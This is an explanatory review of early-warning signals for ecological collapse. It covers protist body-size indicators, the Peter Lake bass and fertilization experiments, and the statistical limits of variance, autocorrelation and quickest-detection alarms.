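The cells shrink because each one eats less, and they would presumably also shrink on a reduced ration that the population could survive indefinitely. This shrinkage is distinct from critical slowing down, which concerns how fast a population returns after a disturbance. Clements and Ozgul therefore expected the mean size to fall and the spread perhaps to grow, but they did not expect autocorrelation to rise in the size data.

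Average size is also easier to measure than abundance from a small sample. At five predators per millilitre, a one-millilitre sample contains five on average, but the count varies by about 45 per cent through chance alone. If widths vary by 10 micrometres around a mean of 80, the average of five widths is uncertain by about 6 per cent. The relative counting error also grows as the population shrinks, which inflates the coefficient of variation in abundance.

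### Adding the signals together

Clements and Ozgul computed five indicators from the counts: the coefficient of variation, two estimates of autocorrelation, the return rate (the inverse of one of those estimates) and the strength of slow swings relative to fast ones. The mean and standard deviation of body width made seven. To add quantities with different units, they standardized each one against its own history, as Drake and Griffen had done for water fleas:

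standardized value = (today's value − mean of all values so far) / standard deviation of all values so far

They reversed the sign of indicators that should fall before a collapse, such as mean width, and then added the indicators together. The sum triggers a warning when it exceeds its running mean by one or two running standard deviations. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Indicator | Mean so far | Standard deviation so far | Today | Contribution |
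|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean width (micrometres) | 80 | 4 | 74 | +1.5 |
| Standard deviation of width | 10 | 2 | 13 | +1.5 |
| Coefficient of variation of counts | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.36 | +1.2 |

The sum of the indicators is 4.2. If earlier sums averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.7, an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the mean would be 3.5, so the sum would trigger the alarm even though no single indicator is two standard deviations from its own mean. Adding indicators helps because random errors in unrelated indicators partly cancel. The two autocorrelation estimates and the return rate carry almost the same information, so adding all three helps little.

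The running baseline makes the method insensitive to some declines. Each day's value is included in the mean and standard deviation it is compared with, so no reading before the sixth can trigger a two-deviation alarm, however extreme it is. If width falls by the same amount every day from the first reading, it never gets more than 1.73 standard deviations from its running mean. Someone who starts measuring halfway through a steady decline may therefore get no alarm.

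Longer records raise the risk of false alarms. If daily readings were independent and normally distributed, a healthy population would have a 37 per cent chance of crossing the two-standard-deviation threshold within 20 days, and a 99 per cent chance within 200. The real risk is lower because running statistics change slowly, so the readings aren't independent, but Clements and Ozgul acknowledge the problem and suggest raising the threshold as the record lengthens. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* looks for several consecutive signals, which should also reduce false alarms.

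### What the alarms caught

The researchers tested indices built from all 127 combinations of the seven indicators. With the alarm set at one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before the tipping point, but more than half of the well-fed populations also triggered an alarm. At two standard deviations, about 10 per cent of the well-fed populations triggered an alarm, and the best indices detected up to 65 per cent of the collapses. At this threshold, indices that included body size gave fewer false alarms and detected more collapses, with warnings up to 11 days ahead. The best index overall was the one in the worked example.

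These rates are rough because the samples are small. The 10 per cent false-alarm rate represents one of ten controls, and the 65 per cent detection rate represents about ten of 16 collapsing populations. If the rates held among 1,000 monitored populations, 100 of them approaching collapse, the method would give 65 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so about two alarms in five would be correct. That proportion is similar to the likelihood method's for the water-flea population H6, but this method would catch nearly twice as many of the collapses.

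Clements and Ozgul also ranked the indices by the share of collapses caught minus the share of controls that raised an alarm.

| Index built from | Possible indices | In the best 20 at one deviation | In the best 20 at two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 31 | 8 | 3 |
| Body size only | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 93 | 12 | 15 |

The researchers emphasize that 17 of the 20 best indices at two deviations (85 per cent) included body size. But 96 of the 127 possible indices include it, so 20 picked at random would contain about 15. At one deviation, only 12 of the best 20 included it. The results for indices built from size alone are more striking. Two of the three possible ones were among the best 20 at two deviations, and one of those was in the best five. Size may account for most of the indices' performance, with counts adding only a little. The indices overlap too much for this to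 be a proper test, and choosing the best of 127 after seeing the results makes them look better than they would on new populations.

The lead times also need careful interpretation. The researchers used the last 20 daily readings before each tipping point and nothing from before day 12, so no tipping point can have come much before day 31. In the fastest treatment, the food ran out on day 28. If a population in that treatment tipped on day 31, a warning 11 days ahead would have come two days after the food cuts began, but a warning 16 days ahead would have come before the cuts and must have been a false alarm. The longest genuine warnings probably came from the slower treatments.

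As in the water-flea experiment, no group received a reduced ration that was still enough to sustain it. The 10 per cent false-alarm rate therefore applies only to well-fed populations. Because body size responds directly to food, the index might give false alarms much more often in a population that is short of food but not collapsing.

### Short and sparse records

Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (*Effect of time-series length and resolution*, 2019) studied how much data is needed to detect the warning signals. They simulated harvested populations approaching a fold or a transcritical bifurcation, then shortened the time series and kept fewer readings. They counted a collapse as missed if Kendall's τ for the indicator was zero or negative.

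When harvesting increased quickly, counts covering fewer than about ten generations failed to predict half of the collapses, no better than chance. When harvesting increased at a moderate speed, about five generations were enough. Ten generations of Atlantic bluefin tuna take 22 to 35 years, but the median record in the Living Planet Index, a database of wildlife counts, covers six years.

The researchers then ran the same analysis on the *Didinium* data. Adding mean body size to either autocorrelation or standard deviation strengthened the trend at every speed of decline, and the combined signal from readings every second day was more reliable than daily counts alone. It failed only under the slowest decline, when autocorrelation plus size had less than five generations of data. With sparser readings and the fastest decline, the standard deviation of counts alone missed 90 per cent of collapses.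 A miss rate that far above half means that the standard deviation was usually falling, presumably because the populations were shrinking.

Arkilanian and colleagues left out the populations on constant food, so this comparison measures missed collapses but not false alarms. Any measure that falls as food is reduced would do well on such a test. The result is therefore good evidence that a trend in body size can still be detected when sampling is poor, but weaker evidence that the trend distinguishes populations that will collapse from those that won't.

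The required lengths also depend on an uncertain generation time. Clements and Ozgul equate ten days with about 20 *Didinium* generations, whereas Arkilanian and colleagues put a generation at roughly two days, so ten days would be about five generations.

### When size leads and when it lags

Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, modeled a population in which survival and reproduction depend on one trait, such as size. The environment sets the best value of the trait, θ, and an individual with value z has its fitness multiplied by

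W = e^(−(z − θ)²/(2w²))

where w is how much mismatch the individual can tolerate. When the environment changes, θ moves and the average trait follows in two ways. Individuals adjust within their lifetimes, which biologists call plasticity, and natural selection favours those already closer to the new optimum.

The trait shifted before abundance declined when the environment changed at a slow to medium speed. Plasticity, genetic variation, a high reproductive rate and a predictable environment all helped the trait shift first. Reproduction matters because a population can persist only while R × W is at least 1, where R is the number of surviving offspring per individual in good, uncrowded conditions. Ignoring differences among individuals, the equation gives a maximum tolerable mismatch of 0.6w when R is 1.2 and nearly 1.2w when R is 2. A fast-breeding population therefore has more time for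 its trait to shift before its abundance declines. When the environment changes quickly, the trait cannot keep up, the mismatch grows, and abundance may fall first.

Trait change in this model helps the population cope, whereas the *Didinium* shrank mainly because they were starving. An observer who sees only the trait shift could mistake one for the other. The model also implies that trait change gives the least warning in populations with too little plasticity or genetic variation to adjust much. Baruah and colleagues checked their predictions against the same *Didinium* experiment, so the agreement is not independent support.

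### Swimming speed as an earlier signal

In their experiment on *Paramecium*, Cerini and colleagues added behaviour. A camera filmed each population every three hours, and software measured the cells' speed, length and number. Under rising copper, the polluted populations diverged from the controls in this order:

| Change | Hours after copper was first added | Hours before collapse |
|---|---|---|
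| Slower swimming | 73 | 48 |
| Shorter cells | 91 | 30 |
| Higher coefficient of variation | About 95 | 26 |
| Lower abundance | 111 | 10 |

Collapse here means a fall below 10 per cent of the earlier abundance. Swimming speed gave almost a full generation more warning than the coefficient of variation, but cell length gave only about four hours more. The estimate for cell length has an uncertainty range of 88 to 103 hours, so it is uncertain whether cell length gave earlier warning than the coefficient of variation.

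In a second analysis, the researchers looked for a bend in each population's own record. The estimated changes in speed and length were only eight hours apart, with wide overlap, and the estimated change in abundance came at 137 hours, after the collapse in the table. The evidence that both traits changed before abundance is therefore stronger than the evidence for which trait changed first. The software missed motionless cells, so speed somewhat affected the counts, but the researchers checked the videos and found that the counts closely matched the visible cells.

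The protists' speed dropped and then seemed to level off before their numbers fell, so someone measuring only speed could have concluded that they had adjusted to the copper. Cerini and colleagues recommend watching for a change in behaviour followed by a change in body size, because the second change suggests that the adjustment is failing.

### Knowing which trait to watch

Unlike variance and autocorrelation, trait-based warnings require knowing which trait responds to the stress and in which direction. When Cerini and colleagues introduced predatory flatworms, the *Paramecium* populations declined with no clear change in speed or length, so neither trait would have been much use as a warning.

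Assuming the wrong direction of change in a trait is worse than choosing an irrelevant trait. If predators killed many individuals, the survivors might grow larger on the extra food. In the worked example, a width 1.5 standard deviations above its mean would then contribute −1.5 instead of +1.5, because the calculation assumes that size falls before a collapse. The sum would drop from 4.2 to 1.2, and including the size data would have suppressed a justified warning.

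Trait-based warning signals are less general, but generality was already limited, since the signals in yeast also depended on the driver. Food shortage, warming and pollution all tend to reduce body size, so a manager may often be able to make a reasonable guess about how size will change. In *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation*, Clements, Baruah and Ozgul (2021) warmed populations of another protist, *Askenasia volvox*, at two speeds and in two qualities of habitat. Signals that included body size again forecast collapse more reliably than those based on abundance alone. Measuring size therefore seems worth the loss of generality when the observer knows the likely stress.

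The main example outside the laboratory is whaling. *Science at Risk* (2025) describes an analysis of whale sizes and catches in which warning signals appeared up to 40 years before the global collapse of whale populations. Whalers may have taken the largest animals first, in which case the shrinking sizes partly reflected the hunting itself. For species that call, *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) proposes estimating body size from call features such as pitch and loudness, so that one set of recordings could track both size and relative abundance.

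## Adding bass to Peter Lake, 2008 to 2010

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues reported a test of the warning signals on a whole ecosystem. They added bass, a top predator, to Peter Lake in small batches and tracked the lake's fish, zooplankton and algae for three summers.

Peter Lake, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, covers 2.6 hectares. An earthen dike separates it from Paul Lake, which has a similar shape and chemistry. Largemouth bass had dominated Paul for at least 30 years, and the lake held 200 to 330 adult bass during the experiment. Peter once had a similar fish community, but earlier experiments removed most of its bass, and small fish had dominated it since 1991. The researchers left Paul alone as the reference lake, so that any effect of weather would appear in both lakes' records.

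Paul was already in the state that Peter was meant to reach. A second lake full of small fish would have shown more directly how much such a lake fluctuates when undisturbed. Older samples provide some of this information. From 2005 to 2007, chlorophyll (a pigment used to estimate the amount of algae) varied less relative to its mean in Peter than in Paul.

### From bass to algae

Small fish hold back the growth of young bass, so few of them reach adulthood in a lake full of small fish. If adult bass become numerous enough to suppress the small fish, more young bass survive and the bass population grows. Each state therefore tends to maintain itself. In *Evidence of alternate attractors from a whole-ecosystem regime shift experiment*, Seekell, Cline and colleagues (2013) report that a model of Peter's food web had two stable states for this reason.

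Bass eat some of the small fish and frighten the rest out of open water. Small fish eat zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that include water fleas, so with fewer small fish in open water, larger zooplankton thrive there and eat more algae. The researchers expected the amounts of zooplankton and algae to oscillate while the food web reorganized.

Peter began with about 39 adult bass. The researchers first added 1,200 golden shiners, a small fish, to slow the lake's change enough for the signals to be detectable. They then added 12 adult bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. Even if none died, Peter then had only about 81 adults, far fewer than Paul. Most of the new predators came from the 2009 spawning, which left an estimated 1,281 young bass in the lake by late August (95 per cent confidence interval 1,088 to 1,560).

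The surviving young bass began eating fish as they grew in 2010. The small fish declined, and the average length of *Daphnia* rose from about 0.8 to 1 millimetre over the experiment. By about day 230 of 2010 (18 August), the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll.

The driver changed less gradually than the small batches suggest. Each batch raised the number of adult bass by roughly a quarter in a day, and spawning added more than a thousand young fish in one summer. Young bass eat zooplankton at first, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute the smaller size of zooplankton in 2009 partly to these young fish. Some of that summer's swings in algae could therefore have come from a burst of feeding rather than from slower recovery.

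### Five-minute and daily records

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes, and the researchers took a water sample every day. For each day, they computed the warning statistics from the previous 28 daily samples. They also tried windows of 14 to 42 days. Windows longer than 21 days gave similar patterns, but those shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results. They restarted the calculation each summer, so it could not give a warning during the first four weeks of sampling.

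The researchers estimated recovery much as in the yeast experiments, from the slope of a line predicting each day's chlorophyll from the previous day's. The return rate is one minus that slope, so a rate near zero means very slow recovery.

| Signal in Peter Lake's chlorophyll | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| High variance | Most of 2009 and early 2010 |
| Return rate near zero | Days 185–210 of 2009 (4–29 July) and until day 206 of 2010 (25 July) |
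| Autocorrelation near one | About days 180–215 of 2009 and until about day 210 of 2010 |
| Skewness | High in 2009, then swinging between low and high in 2010 |
| Stronger slow swings | Late 2008, much of 2009 and the first half of 2010 |

The last row, from the five-minute record, compares swings lasting more than a day with swings lasting 15 minutes to three hours.

At times in 2009 and 2010, the variance was much higher in Peter than in Paul. The coefficient of variation rose too, so a larger amount of algae alone does not explain the extra variance. But the return rate and the autocorrelation are almost the same measurement, so the five signals are not five separate confirmations. When recovery is slow, a 28-day window is also equivalent to few independent readings, about three at an autocorrelation of 0.9.

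### Clusters of turbulent days

Seekell, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Conditional Heteroskedasticity Forecasts Regime Shift in a Whole-Ecosystem Experiment*, looked for another pattern in the same lakes: conditional heteroskedasticity, in which the size of one day's fluctuations tends to resemble the size of the previous day's. If variance rises before a regime shift, the record leading up to the shift will contain a period of small fluctuations followed by a period of large ones.

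The researchers predicted each day's chlorophyll from the previous four days, squared the prediction errors, and tested whether large squared errors tended to follow one another. In their 50-day windows, a correlation of about 0.25 between successive squared errors was enough to signal a warning at p < 0.1. Because the test has a built-in threshold, an observer does not have to judge by eye whether variance is high. In an earlier modeling study, *Conditional heteroskedasticity as a leading indicator of ecological regime shifts* (2011), Seekell, Carpenter and Pace had found this pattern before all four types of transition they simulated, but not in models without a transition.

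In Peter's chlorophyll, the signal was present for almost all of 2009 and the first half of 2010, then disappeared. Paul's chlorophyll gave no signal in four summers, but this is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems, because a summer of 110 daily readings contains only two non-overlapping 50-day windows. If the test raised a false alarm in a fifth of such windows, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of no false alarms in eight windows.

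Catches of small fish gave a signal even earlier, in the second half of 2008. But trap catches depend on both the number of fish and their location, and the small fish moved towards the shore once the first bass arrived. Such an early signal may be a direct response to the driver, as with the first food cut in the water-flea experiment. The catches also produced a brief false alarm in 2011, after the food web had settled, when cold weather drove spawning sunfish off their nests.

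### Oxygen, metabolism and zooplankton

Daily sampling takes a lot of work, so Batt (2014), in *Understanding and anticipating change in aquatic ecosystems*, tested whether automatic sensors could provide the warning. The analysis first appeared as an article in 2013. The sensors recorded oxygen, pH and chlorophyll, and Batt used the readings to estimate the lake's metabolism, meaning how fast its organisms produced and consumed oxygen. The direct measurements showed warning signals before the regime shift was complete, but the metabolic rates showed none.

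This was surprising because metabolism reflects the activity of the whole ecosystem. One likely reason for the result is that analysts have to infer metabolic rates from small changes in oxygen, after allowing for gas exchanged with the air. In a separate study in the dissertation, Batt had to discard days on which the fitted rates had an impossible sign.

Batt's team dated the warnings with quickest detection, a sequential test that raises an alarm once the evidence of a departure from a baseline passes a preset level. For some variables, the "day of first alarm" came more than a year before the major shift, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Limnology researchers find early warning indicators of major ecological change*. Batt reached these dates after two and a half years of analysis, in which he says he calculated metabolism "a thousand different ways", so researchers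 at the lake in 2009 would not have known to trust the oxygen readings over the metabolic rates.

The warning from zooplankton came much later. In *Zooplankton provide early warning of a regime shift*, Pace, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that variance and autocorrelation in zooplankton biomass were similar in the two lakes in 2008 and 2009, and did not rise in Peter until 2010.

| Record from Peter Lake | First signal | Time before the lakes converged |
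|---|---|---|
| Small-fish catches, clustered variance | Second half of 2008 | Nearly two years |
| Daily chlorophyll, return rate near zero | July 2009 | 13 months |
| Zooplankton, variance and autocorrelation | Summer 2010 | About two months at most |
| Metabolic rates | None | None |

A model calibrated for Peter Lake had predicted that the signals would appear in chlorophyll after the first bass arrived, so Carpenter and colleagues had a reason to choose it. This makes the result more convincing than if they had searched many variables for a signal. However, the choice relied on a working model of the ecosystem, which generic signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

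### More than a year before what?

In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter calls the warning "a strong signal" and says that a field experiment has validated the concept. According to the scientific article, the signals appeared more than a year before the food-web transition was complete. This is correct, because the return rate was near zero by 4 July 2009 and the lakes converged 410 days later. But a manager would want to know how much time remained before the change became hard to stop, which depends on which event counts as the shift.

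| Event | Approximate date | Warning, counting from 4 July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| The two lakes have converged | 18 August 2010 | 410 days |
| The young bass start eating small fish | Mid-2010 | About a year |
| Researchers estimate over a thousand young bass | 28 August 2009 | 55 days |
| Small-fish catches fall and begin to oscillate | Soon after the first bass, July 2008 | None, as the signal came about a year later |

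The third row matters because the large 2009 generation of fish may already have made the lake's change inevitable. If so, the warning was shorter than 55 days, or there was none, because those fish hatched before the researchers counted them. The last row follows the 2013 analysis by Seekell and colleagues, who write that the transition began soon after the first addition of bass. Carpenter and colleagues likewise say that the signals could be detected during the transition.

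Nobody located a tipping point in Peter Lake, and Seekell and colleagues say they could not calculate a threshold from their analysis. Later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. An essay in *Science*, *Early warning signals indicate impending ecosystem regime changes* (2016), describes a warning that lasted "until the tipping point was passed", and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes signals increasing as the lake approached its critical point.

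### What kind of transition was it?

The bass may have tipped Peter Lake from one stable state into another, as the model predicted. Or they may simply have eaten and frightened the small fish without changing the lake's feedbacks. Then the small fish would still decline as the bass increased, but there would be no threshold to warn about.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out simple explanations by testing for nonlinearity. In a linear model, each day's chlorophyll is a weighted sum of earlier values plus random shocks. Such a model can produce long swings, and also bursts of variance if the size of the shocks varies over time. The researchers fitted a model of this kind to each lake and used the Brock–Dechert–Scheinkman test to look for patterns the model had not explained. They shuffled the leftover values 10,000 times to estimate how much pattern would appear by chance. The p value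 was 0.011 for Peter and 0.184 for Paul.

The result is evidence of nonlinear dynamics in Peter Lake, but it doesn't establish that the lake had two stable states, because ordinary predator-prey cycles are also nonlinear. Similarly, the failure to detect nonlinearity in Paul Lake doesn't show that the lake behaved linearly.

In 2013, Seekell and colleagues applied the same test to the small-fish catches with 24 combinations of settings, and 21 gave a p value below 0.05. This shows that the result is robust to the settings, but the 24 tests are not independent evidence because they all used the same data. The researchers also plotted the catches against their values three days later. The points stayed around a centre before the first bass addition and after the last one, but traced loops in between. The researchers concluded that the lake had left one stable state, entered a limit cycle (a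 repeating oscillation) and settled in a new stable state.

The two steady periods lasted about eight weeks in 2008 and about ten weeks in 2011, which is short for a lake whose bass live around ten years. The second period began when the researchers added 32 more bass to keep a harsh winter from undoing the change. Leaving the lake alone for several years would have shown more clearly whether the new state could maintain itself.

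A limit cycle would also change what the warning signals mean. A smooth 30-day cycle, sampled daily, has an autocorrelation of about 0.98 and a return rate of about 0.02, even if the system is not recovering more slowly. Chlorophyll oscillated strongly in 2009 and early 2010, when its return rate was near zero. The low return rate might therefore reflect the oscillation. If so, it showed that the lake was already changing, not how close it was to a fold.

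Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the precise mechanism, but argue that theory predicts these signals before a wide class of nonlinear transitions, so the signals can be useful even when nobody knows which kind is coming. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) supports this with simulations in which a method that assumed little about the system's structure detected a rise in a measure of variance before a critical transition.

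Kéfi and colleagues found warning signals even before gentle declines, so the signals cannot show which kind of change occurred. Seekell and colleagues nevertheless cite the joint rise in variance and autocorrelation as strong supporting evidence that Peter Lake moved between two stable states. It is circular to use the signals to help establish the regime shift and then use the regime shift to validate the signals.

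### Inferring a regime shift from its indicators

In 2017, Spears, Futter and colleagues, in *Ecological Resilience in Lakes and the Conjunction Fallacy*, criticized this kind of reasoning across lake research. A conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They argue that researchers often assume a regime shift happened because they found a signal, although both the signal and the shift are uncertain. They propose estimating the two separately:

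P(signal and shift) = P(signal) × P(shift, given a signal)

The Peter Lake experiment cannot be used to estimate how often similar lakes show a signal and then shift, or how likely a shift is once a signal appears, because it tested one lake that the researchers deliberately pushed towards a shift. If 20 of 100 similar lakes showed a signal and five of those 20 then shifted, the probability of both would be 5 per cent, and the probability of a shift given a signal would be 25 per cent. The other 15 signals would be false alarms, and each could lead to an expensive and unnecessary intervention.

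Spears and colleagues call the Peter Lake work the most comprehensive study of its kind, but point out that the indicators behaved differently from one another and that similar fluctuations occurred after the shift. The second point only partly fits the clustered-variance results, in which chlorophyll gave no alarm in 2011 and small-fish catches gave one brief alarm. They also question whether two lakes change similarly enough for daily comparisons.

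Spears and colleagues compared Peter Lake with a nine-month experiment in tanks that imitated shallow lakes. Heavy nitrogen loading killed all the underwater plants, which is a well-known regime shift, but no clear signal appeared before the plants began to decline. If anything, conditions were more stable in the tanks with the most nitrogen. The missing signal does not refute the theory, because the theory predicts slowing only before certain transitions and Spears and colleagues could not tell what form this one took. But a manager relying on such a signal would have had no clear warning that the plants were about to decline.

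Even a reliable warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Carpenter and colleagues did not try to reverse the change in Peter Lake after the signals appeared, for example by removing bass in July 2009. They note that in models, prompt action after a warning reverses some regime shifts but not others, and they call this a key question for future field experiments.

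## Stopping the nutrients when the alarm sounded

In the summer of 2015, researchers fertilized Peter Lake until its warning signals passed limits they had set in advance, then stopped to see whether the algal bloom would subside. The algae died back, and the lake soon resembled its unfertilized neighbour. Michael Pace of the University of Virginia led the experiment, published as *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017).

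An earlier model had given reason to doubt that a warning would come in time. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, simulated a fishery affected by angling, which managers can cut quickly, and shoreline development, which they can reverse only gradually. Large rises in the indicators came only once a regime shift had begun, often too late to avert it. Biggs and colleagues recommended finding a critical level of each indicator at which to act, instead of waiting for a noticeable change. Peter Lake was a good place to try this because the researchers added the nutrients themselves and could stop within a day.

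### Three lakes and a daily dose

Paul Lake was again the reference lake and received no nutrients. The researchers fertilized a third lake, Tuesday Lake, throughout the experiment to see what would happen if they didn't stop.

Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019) report in *Time scale of resilience loss* that the researchers added dissolved phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter's surface water every day from 1 June (day 152 of the year) until 29 June (day 180). Each dose contained 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, or about 80 grams for the whole lake, and 15 atoms of nitrogen for every atom of phosphorus.

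Four weeks of doses added about 84 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre. Peter's warm upper layer is 2 to 4 metres deep in summer, so if all the phosphorus had stayed there, it would have raised the concentration by 21 to 42 micrograms per litre. The lake normally contains 10 to 15 micrograms per litre, and the measured peak was 39, so much of the added phosphorus was probably still in the upper water, where algae could use it.

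The researchers tracked chlorophyll, phycocyanin (a pigment that indicates the amount of cyanobacteria), and oxygen saturation, which rises as photosynthesis increases. They computed the standard deviation and autocorrelation of each in 28-day rolling windows, which gave them six indicators to compare with Paul Lake's.

### How the alarm accumulates evidence

A stopping rule has to distinguish a real change from a few odd days. The researchers used quickest detection, a test that *A new approach for rapid detection of nearby thresholds* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2014) had adapted to ecological records. Batt's team had applied the test to the bass experiment only after it was over, but in 2015 the researchers used the test during the experiment to decide when to stop adding nutrients.

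The test compares two explanations of each new reading, x. Under the first, the fertilized lake's indicator behaves like the reference lake's, and f(x) is the probability of such a reading. Under the second, the indicator has shifted upwards, and the probability is g(x). Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = g(x)/f(x)

A ratio of 5 means that the reading is five times as probable if the indicator has shifted. The test combines it with the evidence from earlier readings:

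R today = (1 + R yesterday) × Λ today

R starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a preset level, A.

In an earlier fertilization experiment, the researchers looked for a rise of more than two standard deviations above the reference lake. If both explanations are bell curves of equal width with means two standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = e^(2z − 2)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the reference mean. A reading exactly halfway between the two means has a z of 1 and a Λ of 1, so it favours neither explanation.

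The numbers below are invented. Suppose the indicator averages 1.0 in the reference lake, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the alarm level is 100.

| Day | Reading in fertilized lake | z | Λ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2 | 7.4 | 36 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2 | 7.4 | 272 |

The alarm sounds on day 5. If the reading had dropped back to 1.0 that day, R would have fallen from 36 to 5, so one or two high readings do not trigger the alarm unless others follow.

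In *Notes*, an entry in his laboratory notebook, Boettiger (2013) wondered why the formula adds evidence when one would expect to multiply likelihood ratios. The formula multiplies the ratios and then adds the products. On day 3, R equals Λ₃ + Λ₂Λ₃ + Λ₁Λ₂Λ₃. Each term measures the evidence for a shift that began on a particular day, and the sum covers every possible starting day because the actual one is unknown.

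The alarm level, A, also affects how often false alarms occur. When nothing has shifted, Λ averages 1, so R grows on average by 1 per reading. With A set at 100, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 100 readings.

This guarantee requires independent readings, but successive 28-day rolling windows share 27 days of data. If one outlying water sample raises the indicator by two standard deviations, the indicator can stay high for four weeks, and the test counts each day's high reading as new evidence. With the settings above, R would pass 100 on the third day. Measuring the actual false-alarm rate therefore requires tests on lakes that are not approaching a bloom.

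Boettiger raised two further objections. First, the test looks for a sudden jump between two fixed levels, but theory predicts that the indicators rise gradually. Second, the baseline in the bass experiment was Paul, which was already in the state the other lake was moving towards, so the comparison could not show whether that lake was fluctuating more than it had in its old state. This objection hardly applies to the fertilization experiment, in which Paul represented the clear, unfertilized state that Peter started from.

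### The course of the bloom

| Lake | Nutrients in 2015 | What the algae did |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | None | Remained the unfertilized baseline |
| Peter | 1 to 29 June | Chlorophyll peaked near 40 micrograms per litre around day 180, then fell rapidly to about Paul's level |
| Tuesday | Throughout | Produced a large bloom |

Phycocyanin, oxygen saturation and pH also fell rapidly in Peter after the nutrient additions stopped. Algae raise the pH of water by removing carbon dioxide, so the changes in all four measurements fit a real decline in the algae, though they are not independent confirmations of it.

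*Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, a University of Virginia news release (Samarrai, 2017), quotes Pace as saying that the system detected warnings "more than two weeks prior to the bloom". If he meant Peter Lake and dated the bloom from its peak around day 180, the first warning came by about day 166, two weeks after the researchers began adding nutrients. They then kept adding them for about two more weeks before stopping.

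Carpenter told PBS Wisconsin, in *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*, that by stopping the nutrients "we were able to prevent the bloom". The research paper's title more accurately calls the result a reversal. These lakes usually contain 5 to 10 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, so Peter Lake had at least four times the usual amount at its peak. Stopping the nutrients may have kept the bloom from growing or lasting, but anyone taking drinking water from the lake would already have had a bloom to deal with.

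The bloom's growth alone can also trigger the alarm. If chlorophyll rises in a straight line from 5 to 40 over a 28-day window, its standard deviation is about 10 and its autocorrelation is close to 1, even with no random fluctuations. Unless an analyst first removes the trend, an alarm may therefore mean only that the algae are increasing, which a plain chlorophyll reading would also show.

Batt and colleagues removed trends and daily cycles from the chlorophyll readings that floating sensors had recorded every five minutes. Autocorrelation still rose sharply in Peter around days 170 to 175, whether they analysed readings taken five minutes, one hour, one day or two days apart. Managers would therefore not have to find exactly the right sampling interval. Autocorrelation in Paul, the reference lake, also peaked around day 170, presumably because of weather that affected both lakes. Without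 Paul for comparison, an observer could have mistaken part of that shared rise for a loss of resilience.

### Had the bloom already faded?

The sensor record casts doubt on the main result. It shows chlorophyll in Peter Lake peaking around days 160 to 170 and already low near day 180, when the researchers stopped the nutrients. If the record is right, stopping the nutrients cannot have caused the decline, and the warning also came late, because autocorrelation rose sharply at about the end of the peak.

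The two records may differ because they come from different ways of measuring chlorophyll. The peak near day 180 comes from the daily water samples, whereas the sensors shine light on the water half a metre down and measure how strongly the chlorophyll glows. Such sensors tend to underestimate cyanobacteria, whose chlorophyll glows only weakly. If cyanobacteria replaced other algae in late June, the sensor reading could have fallen while the total amount of algae kept rising.

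This is only a possible explanation, but if it is correct, the published account would hold, and the water samples are probably the better guide to the amount of algae. Comparing the sensor readings with the phycocyanin samples day by day would show whether cyanobacteria took over at the time this explanation requires.

The shape of the sensor record also affects the warning signal. Subtracting a straight-line trend doesn't remove a hump, and a peak between days 160 and 170 stays in a 28-day window until nearly day 200. Autocorrelation in Peter Lake was elevated from about day 170 to day 210, and some of that increase probably reflects the bloom passing through the window rather than slow recovery from small disturbances.

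### Would the bloom have ended anyway?

Even if chlorophyll peaked on the day the nutrients were stopped, it might have declined anyway. Blooms can crash when the algae run out of a nutrient or when zooplankton eat them faster than they grow. In a later fertilization experiment, a large bloom crashed and a smaller one followed. Sensors in Peter Lake recorded a second peak near day 220, about 40 days after the last dose, so algae in this lake could increase again without new fertilizer.

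Batt and colleagues compare the experiment to models in which extra nutrients cause a Hopf bifurcation, the onset of repeated cycles. If that comparison is right, the algae would have fallen after every peak as part of the cycle, so a decline alone is weak evidence that stopping the nutrients worked.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all such blooms would crash within the same few weeks even if the nutrients continued. A crash after the nutrients were cut off would then be at most twice as likely if stopping them helps as if it makes no difference, so one crash would be weak evidence of a benefit.

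The researchers included Tuesday Lake to deal with this problem, and its large bloom shows that continued fertilization could sustain a bloom in a nearby lake that summer. But Tuesday Lake isn't a matched control for Peter. Its water is darker, and dissolved colour absorbs light that algae need. A bloom there might start later or last longer than one in Peter for reasons unrelated to when the fertilizer stopped.

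Tuesday also behaved differently from one summer to another. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier season in which both lakes received 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day. Chlorophyll increased in Tuesday, but cyanobacteria did not bloom. Because Tuesday bloomed in one fertilized summer and not in another, it cannot show very precisely what would have happened in its neighbour.

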